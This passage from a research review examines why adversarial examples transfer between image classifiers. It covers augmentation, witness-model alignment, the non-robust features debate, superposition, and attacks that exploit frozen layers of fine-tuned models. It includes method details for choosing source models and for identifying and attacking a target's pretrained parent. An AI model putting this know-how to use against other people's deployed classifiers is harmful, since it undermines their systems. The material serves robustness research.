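Benz and colleagues report that a source without batch normalisation transfers better than the same network with it. They attribute this to normalisation making a network rely more on non-robust features, which transfer less well than robust ones. Removing normalisation also makes the gradient steadier, which could explain the result without reference to features, since a multi-step attack would keep moving in a consistent direction. Removing normalisation would probably help an adversarially trained source less, because its gradient cosine was already close to 1.

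### Augmentation and label smoothing

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of data augmentation, each at several strengths.

- Cutout masks a random region of the image and keeps the label.
- Mixup blends two whole images and blends their labels in the same proportion, so that a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a 70/30 label.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly.
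- Label smoothing leaves the image alone but moves some of the label's probability, from 10% to 50% in these tests, to the wrong classes in equal shares.

The next table covers the mildest and strongest settings. The CIFAR-10 figures are untargeted transfer rates to ResNet-50 at 4/255, and the ImageNette figures are for VGG-16 at 8/255. The cosine is again measured against a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

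| Source training | Cosine | CIFAR-10, mild | CIFAR-10, strong | ImageNette, mild | ImageNette, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.141 | 54.3% | 54.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 51.5% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 25.1% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 34.7% | 18.5% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 29.3% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 8.9% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 33.4% | 32.8% | 13.2% | 9.1% |

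Cutout with small masks barely changed the transfer rate, but masks up to 24 pixels wide on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images lowered it by 17 points. The three methods that change labels lowered it far more, even at their mildest settings. Strong CutMix reduced it to a quarter of the standard source's rate.

Label smoothing made the sources smoother on both datasets, but their attacks transferred less well because it reduced gradient similarity so much. With mixup, the source's gradients at the original image had a cosine similarity of 0.160 with those of a VGG-16 also trained with mixup, compared with 0.038 for a standard source. Yet the mixup source's untargeted attacks on such a target succeeded 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the standard source. The greater similarity did not make up for mixup's other effects, perhaps including a change in smoothness, which mixup mostly reduced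 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who knows the target's augmentation gains little by copying it. Copying CutMix lowered untargeted success against a CutMix target from 79.5% to 54.6%, and copying label smoothing lowered it from 72.3% to 46.7%. Copying Cutout raised untargeted success slightly, from 76.3% to 79.1%, but lowered targeted success.

Developers use these methods because they help models generalise, but better generalisation does not necessarily improve transfer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial examples transferred worst from models trained with the strong augmentations that gave the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy. Generalisation concerns a model's answers on ordinary images, whereas an attack depends on how those answers change as the image moves in directions in which ordinary images may never vary. For example, if all real images have a second coordinate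 of zero, the functions $x_1$ and $x_1+10x_2$ classify every real image identically, but the cosine between their gradients is only 0.10.

Another group had found that limiting the size of each layer's weights improved both generalisation and transfer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better transfer to smoothness, since limiting the weights also limits the Jacobian. By the same reasoning, they suspect that the heavy augmentation normally used to train vision transformers makes them worse source models. Adversarial examples from transformers trained with SAM and without that augmentation did transfer better.

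### Soft labels from another model

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same share of probability. A trained model's output is also a soft label, but it varies with the image and shows which classes the model treats as similar. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) used model outputs as labels to improve source models that were already trained.

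Their method works as follows.

1. Choose a second model, trained independently, as the "witness".
2. Pass each training image through both models and measure how far apart their predicted probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
3. Update only the source's weights to reduce the divergence, and stop after one pass through the data.
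4. Attack the adjusted source alone.

This is a form of distillation, but the source starts out fully trained and doesn't have to match the witness exactly. Ma and colleagues stop training early, partly to prevent overfitting to the witness.

They tested the method on ImageNet with 20 PGD steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, averaging over three runs. They used only images that both the source and the target originally classified correctly. The table gives the targets' error rates on adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 source.

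| Witness | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.59% | 43.47% | 22.65% |
| ResNet-18 | 78.45% | 67.85% | 32.25% |
| Another ResNet-50 | 59.57% | 50.06% | 25.30% |
| ResNet-101 | 55.00% | 47.08% | 24.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.83% | 33.43% | 18.48% |

The extra epoch of training cannot explain the gain by itself, because the same procedure with a transformer as witness made the source worse. Smaller witnesses helped more. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to learn many subtle patterns of its own, so a source that imitates it relies more on patterns that other models share. As evidence, they found that perturbations from the adjusted sources contained more coarse, low-frequency structure. However, a small model may also be less confident, and its softer labels could then smooth the source more.

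The method improved both properties that should, in theory, help adversarial examples transfer. The cosine between the gradients of the ResNet-50 source and its ResNet-18 witness rose from 0.043 to 0.096, though the source had learned to imitate that same witness. On clean images, the length of the source's gradient fell from 0.056 to 0.032, and the largest eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix, a measure of curvature, fell from 4.16 to 1.25. Since curvature fell proportionally more than gradient length, the gradient's direction probably also changed more slowly as the input changed.

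Alignment improved transfer from transformer sources with every witness model. Adversarial examples from ViT-B/16 fooled the smaller ViT-S/16 44.58% of the time before alignment, 67.72% after alignment with another ViT-B/16, and 81.75% after alignment with a ResNet-50. Ma and colleagues think that a transformer can learn to imitate a convolutional network more easily than the reverse. The training recipe may also have contributed, because they trained their transformers with mixup, CutMix and label smoothing but used none of these during alignment. The extra epoch may therefore have undone some of the harm these techniques do to transfer.

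An attacker who has a witness model could also attack it and the source model together. Ma and colleagues found that attacking ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 together gave an error rate of 85.36% on DenseNet-121, compared with 92.51% for attacking the aligned ResNet-50 alone. More recently, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, update the source model's weights to resist the perturbation while the attacker is still computing it, then restore them for the next batch of images.

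### Learning rate and weight decay

The evidence on basic training settings is less direct because it comes from varying the target rather than the source. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the target's learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, and attacked it from ten sources with default settings. Lowering a ResNet-18's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 from 0% to 48%, but reduced its clean accuracy from 95% to 83%. Less weight decay and larger batches also made targets trained on the full dataset harder to fool, while momentum had little effect.

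These results are relevant to source models because gradient similarity is the same whichever of the two models the attacker holds. The median cosine similarity between the gradients of a model trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and those of a model trained at a high rate was about 0.25, and it approached zero as the second model's learning rate fell. The models with low learning rates were also less smooth. A model trained at a very low learning rate would therefore probably be a poor source against an ordinary target, but Zimmer and Karame did not use one as a source.

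This is consistent with the finding that transfer peaks just after the learning rate drops, because those source models had first trained at a high rate, whereas Zimmer and Karame's low-rate models started at a low one. For weight decay, the direct evidence is still Gubri and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transferred best when the source used the same value as the targets.

### Limits of changing one setting at a time

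These experiments show more clearly which settings affect transfer than why they do, because nearly every method changed smoothness and gradient similarity together. Changing one setting at a time also doesn't reveal how settings interact. On CIFAR-10, for example, SAM and the gradient penalty each improved transfer, but combining them did not beat SAM alone at 4/255. Rankings of methods are less reliable than findings about each method's own effect, because the methods' strengths have no common scale. Zhang and colleagues limited how much accuracy each method could lose, which is a reasonable common constraint, but it doesn't ensure that they tuned each method equally well, and SAM's results depend heavily on its neighbourhood size.

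Most of these comparisons are also small, because each one requires training many models. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison covers one source architecture on each of two ten-class datasets, and the order of the leading methods changed between the two. Neither order would necessarily hold on full ImageNet or with a transformer as the source. Ma and colleagues used full ImageNet and several architectures, which was feasible because they fine-tuned each source for only one epoch.

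## Experiments with constructed datasets: the non-robust features hypothesis

The experiments so far changed how a source model learns from ordinary images. Researchers can also change the images and labels themselves to control which patterns a network can learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used such datasets to argue that adversarial examples exist because ordinary images contain patterns that help predict the correct class but can be reversed by a small change. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, whether or not a person can see it. Two networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a change that fools one network by reversing those patterns also fools the other.

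### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, which means that for some $\rho>0$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst change an attacker may make, so that for some $\gamma>0$

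$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled images and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$. A feature can be robust at a small perturbation budget and non-robust at a larger one.

### The relabelled datasets

The relabelling experiment mentioned earlier tests whether a network can learn to classify ordinary images from non-robust features alone.

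1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list.
3. Run a targeted PGD attack until the ResNet-50 predicts the new class. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes 100 steps and has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.
4. Label the altered image with the new class. Under the fixed rule, a picture that still looks like a cat now carries the label "deer".
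5. Train a new network on these images, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The table gives the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

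An invented example with two classes, one coarse feature and one fine feature shows how this can happen. The attack can shift both features by their full amounts at once. A feature's "agreement" with the label is the average of their product.

| | Coarse feature | Fine feature |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the correct label, original images | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Largest shift the attack can cause | 0.3 | 1.0 |
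| Agreement with the correct label, worst case | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Agreement with the new label, fixed rule | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agreement with the new label, random labels | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Only the coarse feature is robust. Under the fixed rule, every image swaps class, but its coarse feature still matches the old class, so a network that relies on that feature learns to misclassify ordinary images. A network that relies on the fine feature learns to classify them correctly, because that feature has flipped to match the new class.

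With random labels, neither feature agrees with the new label before the attack, and afterwards each agrees by the amount the attack shifted it. The robust coarse feature therefore helps a little too. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier that used only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-label dataset, the classifier labelled 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. A more flexible classifier might have extracted more. After training on the fixed-rule dataset, it scored 6.81%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had designed the fixed-rule dataset partly to exclude such leakage. The 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-rule dataset is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the 63.3% from the random-label dataset.

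A control experiment supports the same interpretation. When Ilyas and colleagues built the fixed-rule dataset with a robust ResNet-50, the new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, compared with 43.7% and 16.2% when they used the standard ResNet-50. In the robust case, the network had learned from what the images visibly showed, so it labeled cats as deer.

Later proofs show that the result holds beyond one set of images. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* covers networks with one hidden layer trained on mutually orthogonal images. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves that, for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution, the perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a network to generalise from them.

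These results show that useful non-robust features exist, but they don't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them. The attack changes each image until the ResNet-50 predicts the new class, which may make these features stronger than they ever are in a photograph.

### The five-architecture test

If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, architectures that learn more from a source's adversarial examples should also be fooled by them more often. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule dataset made with a ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They then trained the same architectures normally and attacked them with adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. The architectures that had reached higher accuracy after training on the fixed-rule dataset were fooled more often, by both targeted and untargeted attacks.

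The correlation rests on only five points, so its coefficient has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and one unusual architecture could create or destroy the pattern. Some architectures may also learn better from noisy data, whatever features they share with a ResNet-50. The test kept the source fixed and varied the target. An attacker choosing a source would learn more from the reverse experiment, in which several sources each produce a relabelled dataset and one target architecture is trained on each one separately.

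### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that some adversarial examples exploit only the quirks of one model. To make such examples for a ResNet-18, $f$, he trained ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random weights. His attack minimises

$$L(f,x,y_{\mathrm{new}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

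The first term makes $f$ predict the chosen wrong class, and the second makes the other ten keep predicting the right one. The table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from repeating the fixed-rule experiment with each kind of example.

| Attack | Fools the source | Fools a new ResNet-18 | Accuracy after relabelling, correct labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
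|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its source model almost every time, but its examples rarely fooled another network of the same architecture. A network trained on these examples also learned almost nothing that helped with ordinary images.

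Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They took the result as further support for their account of transfer, since examples that didn't transfer also didn't help a new network to learn, and they reported that this dataset falls on the trend line of the five architectures. But the extra point only weakly supports the trend. Nakkiran designed it to be an extreme case, so it provides little evidence about whether learning predicts transfer among ordinary attacks. The second term of his loss also strengthens the patterns of the original class, which by itself would make a new network more likely to learn the shifted labels.

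Nakkiran describes a model's gradient as having one component along features of the data and another that is random and specific to the model. PGD follows both, but only the first should transfer. This fits the earlier finding that averaging many sets of weights makes a better source, because averaging cancels what is specific to each model.

Nakkiran also criticised the definitions, arguing that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition. Goh raised the related problem that adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can produce a feature that counts as both useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their framework allows this but pointed out that the fixed-rule experiment excludes it, because with such features the attack would have flipped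 only the useless part and the new network would have failed on ordinary images. The case for non-robust features therefore depends more on the experiments than on the definitions.

### Why would a slightly robust source transfer better?

Adversarial examples from models made slightly robust by mild adversarial training transfer better than those from standard models. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis. If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, examples from a model trained to rely less on some of them should transfer less well.

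Springer and colleagues propose that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones. A robust feature might respond to the whole shape of a dog, and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. They call such features entangled, to distinguish them from statistical accidents of a dataset that are unrelated to the visible object. One standard network may rely on the nose and another on the ears. A slightly robust source model responds to more of the dog, so an attack on it changes parts that many target models use.

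Suppose a pattern has four parts. A standard source relies equally on parts 1 and 2, and the target on parts 2 and 3, so the cosine between their gradients is 0.5. If the source instead relies equally on all four parts, the cosine rises to 0.71.

To test for entanglement, Springer and colleagues needed test images in which only robust features were useful. They used another method from Ilyas and colleagues, which starts from a randomly chosen image $x_0$ and changes it to solve

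$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

where $g$ is the representation layer of a robust network and $x$ is the image to imitate. The result keeps the label of $x$. Anything left over from $x_0$ is unrelated to that label, so the useful features should be those that the robust network uses.

Springer and colleagues then tested networks trained only on relabelled adversarial examples. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, these networks should do no better than chance on the new test images, and those trained with the fixed rule should do worse. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on nine-class ImageNet. The column headings give the $\ell_2$ training budget of the network used to construct the test images.

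| Network tested | Original images | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, random new labels | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed rule | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet, random new labels | 49.2% | 24.8% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, fixed rule | 38.3% | 25.4% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

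The fixed-rule rows matter most, because leaked robust features would lower those scores. On ImageNet, the scores are about twice chance. On CIFAR-10, they are only one to four points above chance when the test images come from a robust network, so the evidence there is weak. The columns for large budgets are more informative than the one for 1/16, since a feature that survives a change of 1/16 may still be non-robust to a change of 1/2.

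The first row supports the claim that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. A standard ResNet-50 scored 58.3% on images built from the features of another standard ResNet-50, but 79.9% on images built from the features of a slightly robust one. Its accuracy peaked at a budget of 1/32, close to the 1/16 that the same researchers found best for transfer.

Entanglement can explain why adversarial training does not necessarily make a model a poor source, but the four-part example also implies that this training should make the source's gradients more similar to the target's. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, so the improvement in transfer may come more from smoothness than from closer gradient agreement at the original image.

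### Do networks learn robust features first?

Gubri and colleagues used two constructed datasets to begin testing the claim that early stopping works because networks learn robust features first. The "robust" dataset contains training images built from a robust network's features by the method above, and the "non-robust" dataset uses a standard network's features instead.

They trained a ResNet-50 source on each dataset and attacked ten normally trained targets after every epoch. If the explanation were right, transfer from the robust-dataset source would fall during training as transfer from the other source rose. Instead, for all ten targets, transfer from both sources peaked around epochs 50 and 100, when the learning rate dropped, and declined afterwards.

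They then reversed the roles, training one source on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and attacking four targets trained on constructed data: one on the robust dataset, one on the non-robust dataset and two on the relabelled ones. Stopping the source's training at the same point gave the best transfer to all four. If the source had gradually replaced robust features with non-robust ones, its attacks should have kept improving against the last three. The attack budgets ranged from 1/255 to 16/255 to suit each target's vulnerability, so only the timing of the curves can be compared across targets, not their heights.

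The second experiment is stronger because the datasets in the first separate robust and non-robust features imperfectly. A standard network also uses robust features, so the non-robust dataset may contain some. Training on the robust dataset also gives only limited robustness. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, a network trained on it in the ordinary way kept 48.2% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.25 but only 21.9% at size 0.5, where the adversarially trained network kept 70.9%. The relabelled targets in the second experiment avoid or reduce this problem.

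A network can also become vulnerable to adversarial examples during training without learning any non-robust features from the data. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel on this task. The ResNet-18 was robust after one epoch, but once it had fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. This overfitting is consistent with Gubri and colleagues' view that late training makes a source model's representation too specific.

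### Features that depend on the learning method

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification, in which a network learns from labelled images. They trained encoders with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output.

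The next table shows accuracy after training on constructed images, as a fraction of the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

| Dataset and learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

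Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit a particular learning method. They had extracted these features from a supervised network, so they also tested features from the other three methods, and those features carried over just as poorly.

Adversarial examples also transferred well among three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3) but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Matching the target's training method therefore matters when choosing a source model, perhaps more than matching its architecture. Data augmentation may explain part of the gap, since contrastive learning depends on heavy augmentation and several kinds of augmentation make supervised models worse sources.

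This challenges the idea that non-robust features are as real as any others, but it does little to weaken the explanation of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had made their claim about supervised learning, and Engstrom and colleagues had allowed that only certain architectures might be able to learn these features. If attacks transfer through shared fragile features, they should fail where those features don't carry over, as Li and colleagues found.

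### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit overlaps between the features a network stores. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its internal activations, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If 50 features each overlap with a chosen one by 0.1, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.1, the chosen feature rises by 0.5, although each of the 50 contributes only 0.01.

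The idea that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability has been tested on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, while adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, an indirect measure also suggested less superposition in robust models. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so the causal evidence comes only from the small networks.

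On this account, a network can learn from relabelled adversarial examples because each perturbation activates a mixture of useful features that happen to overlap with the attacked one. Transfer then requires two networks to have similar overlaps. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests that they might, because correlations in the training data limit how a network can arrange its features. The best source would be a model that arranges its features similarly to the target, much as in the original hypothesis.

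Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected the two accounts using the same kind of small network with features labelled in advance. The values of the 30 robust features were multiplied by 6, and those of the 70 non-robust features by 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of rarity tested, even where a standard network kept all 100.

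The construction made this outcome likely. The attack budget was roughly 1 or more (a tenth of the average input length), while no non-robust feature could exceed 0.2. A more informative test for transfer would use much smaller training budgets and features of many strengths. It could show whether mild adversarial training removes only the most fragile features and leaves those that other networks share.

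## Experiments on training data and pretrained weights shared with the target

If adversarial examples transfer because networks learn the same fragile patterns, they should transfer even when the source and target were trained on different images from the same distribution, since those images should contain the same patterns. To test this, researchers have to distinguish three kinds of overlap: the two models may have trained on the same images, trained on different images from the same distribution, or inherited weights from the same pretrained model.

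### The same training images

Adversarial examples can fail to transfer even when the source and target models share every training image. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD examples fooled a second ResNet-18 trained on the same images only about half the time.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) gave the attacker the target's training images, architecture and training algorithm, and kept only the weights secret. The experiment tested 100 adversarial examples of each of 1,000 test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, on 100 separately trained targets. Transfer varied far more between original images than between adversarial examples of the same image. A comparison of training sets can therefore be misleading if the attacked images differ between conditions.

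### Disjoint halves and fifths of one dataset

Szegedy and colleagues first observed transfer between networks trained on separate data using two halves of MNIST, with 30,000 images each. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks behave much like a linear classifier trained on the same data. A learning algorithm that generalises finds similar weights from any large sample, so the resulting models have similar weaknesses.

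Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, divided 50,000 MNIST images into five non-overlapping sets of 10,000. They trained one model on each set and tested every pair. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% transferred between convolutional networks.

These figures come from a very strong attack, which could change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness levels. They also include images that the target would have misclassified without the attack. Because no two models of the same kind shared a training set, the experiment shows that many adversarial examples transfer without shared training images, but not how many more would transfer with them.

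### Transformed copies of one dataset

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) trained 15 small convolutional networks, one on the original MNIST images and 14 on shifted, flipped or rotated copies. Each network applied its own transformation to an image before classifying it. To attack, the researchers transformed an image for the source network, computed the perturbation, reversed the transformation and gave the result to the other networks.

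With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, an average of 59.71% of the PGD examples that fooled the source network also fooled a given other network. Two of the transformations, flipping an image both horizontally and vertically and rotating it by 180 degrees, are the same, so those two networks had learned from identical images. PGD examples transferred between them at rates of 60.55% and 66.68%, depending on the direction, close to the average for all pairs.

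Sharing training images thus increased transfer little here, and chance differences in training mattered more. PGD examples from the network trained on the original images fooled one of the two networks trained on identical data 75.32% of the time and the other 57.23%. Flipping the images is also a mild change for a convolutional network, which can learn mirrored digits with mirrored filters, so the result may not extend to transformations that remove information.

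The strength of the attack made a much larger difference. The table gives average transfer rates from the network trained on the original images.

| Attack | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.3 | 65.88% |
| Fast gradient sign, budget 0.3 | 49.53% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.97% |
| DeepFool | 2.31% |

The last two attacks look for the smallest change that fools the source, and they mostly failed to transfer, even between the two networks trained on identical images. Strong attacks transfer about half the time or more when digit networks share only a distribution. None of these experiments increased the overlap in training images step by step.

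### Images collected separately

A real attacker usually has to collect their own images, which may differ systematically from the target's. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) gathered images from Bing and Google for three two-class tasks (bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women). After removing duplicates and errors, they kept 10,000 images per task from each search engine. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each set at four levels of class balance, for a total of 72 models.

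Changing the architecture reduced attack success more than changing the image source. Attacks did much better when source and target had the same architecture, whether or not their images came from the same search engine. With different architectures, most attacks almost failed.

The evidence that changing the image source reduces transfer is less clear. To test this, Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained source models on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. The source and target were trained on different data in both cases, so a difference in results shows only that direction matters. They saw such a difference for men and women, where the Google-trained targets were less accurate and easier to fool. But the significant result they report (p = 0.01) is for cats and dogs, where they describe the two distributions as almost overlapping.

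Class balance also affected transfer. In classifying images as men or women, when men made up only a fifth of the target's training images, the attack that transferred best was always effective on pictures of men, regardless of the source's class balance, but making the target misclassify a picture of a woman was extremely hard. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) holds class balance fixed and varies only the dataset and architecture, which separates the effects of mismatched datasets and mismatched architectures more cleanly.

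Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, so their models with the same architecture probably also started from the same weights. Shared weights may therefore explain part of the apparent advantage of a shared architecture.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Fine-tuning adapts a parent model already trained on a large dataset. The developer copies the parent's layers, replaces the last one with a new layer for the new classes, and trains on a smaller set of images. The developer often freezes the early layers, leaving their weights unchanged, because they detect edges, textures and shapes that are useful for many tasks. If the parent is public, an attacker can compute exactly what the frozen layers output.

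Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, based an attack on this. Much as in Springer and colleagues' representation test, the attacker alters an image $x$ so that its representation resembles that of a second image $x_t$, here one of the class they want the target to predict. The altered image $x'$ solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \|T_K(x')-T_K(x_t)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x)<P$$

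Here $T_K$ is the output of the parent's first $K$ layers, $d$ measures visible distortion and $P$ is the perturbation budget. If the target has kept those layers and their outputs for the two images match exactly, every later layer receives the same input for both, so the target must give them the same label whatever its later weights are.

An altered image can receive the chosen label even if its representation only approximately matches that of $x_t$. Suppose only the last layer is new and it gives class $j$ the score $w_j\cdot T(x)+b_j$. If the two representations are a distance $r$ apart, the gap between the scores of classes $j$ and $k$ can differ between the images by at most $\|w_j-w_k\|_2\,r$. If the chosen class leads every other class by at least 6 points on $x_t$, and $\|w_j-w_k\|_2$ is at most 2 for every pair of classes, any altered image with $r$ below 3 receives the chosen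 label. This argument doesn't depend on the parent's own classes, so they don't have to match the target's.

### Success by number of frozen layers

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four fine-tuned models. For each task, they used the amount of freezing that gave the best clean accuracy. They measured distortion with DSSIM, a score for structural change that runs from 0 (identical images) to 1.

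| Task | Parent | Layers frozen | DSSIM budget | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG-16 | 15 of 16 | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 10 of 16 | 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 0 of 50 | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The paper also gives the traffic-sign budget as 0.005 in one place. Success fell as developers retrained more layers, but the tasks, budgets and some of the parents also changed. The untargeted result for irises is weak evidence for transfer because that target was very sensitive to noise and made mistakes whichever layer the attacker used.

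Attacking different layers of the same parent while keeping the target fixed gives better evidence. On traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and fell when the attacker matched deeper layers that fine-tuning had changed. On faces, targeted success was above 88.4% at layers 13 to 15 but about 1.2% at layer 10 and below. Early layers respond to lines and edges, and a small perturbation can't easily make one image's lines and edges resemble another's. The best layer to attack was therefore the deepest one that the target had kept from the parent.

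Retraining more layers is not always a practical defence, because it can sharply reduce the target's accuracy. With 50 training images per face, the target was 97.69% accurate when 15 layers were frozen but only 19.1% accurate when 13 were.

An attacker who doesn't know which parent the developer used can sometimes find out with a few queries. Wang, Yao and colleagues made images that drove a candidate parent's last hidden representation to zero. If the target has the same frozen layers, its scores for such an image equal the last layer's bias terms $b_j$, which are nearly equal to one another. Inequality among the scores, measured from 0 to 1, was below 0.058 for the right parent and above 0.443 for wrong ones. The method worked only when the developer had retrained just the last layer.

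### Attacking the parent's labels or its representation

An ordinary attack on the parent, which tries to make it predict a wrong class from its own label set, did not transfer in these tests. Wang, Yao and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which succeeded on fewer than 0.3% of images on all four targets. They concluded that a target with a new last layer has different decision boundaries from its parent. *Smart App Attack* (2022) reached the same conclusion with three parents fine-tuned to recognise flowers.

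*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) presents a more optimistic view of attacks on the parent's output, suggesting that each of the fine-tuned model's class scores may be roughly a weighted sum of the parent's scores, so a large disturbance to the parent's scores should also disturb the target's. Both views could be right. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes the smallest change that crosses the parent's boundary, and such changes transferred poorly even between digit networks with the same classes, so the 0.3% figure may reflect the choice of attack as well as the change of labels.

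Attacks on a model's representation can work without information about the target's classes. The one in *Headless Horseman* (2020) lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by over 40%. The attack in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* requires only the public pretrained model that the target was built from. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) showed that even targeted attacks can transfer between models with no classes in common.

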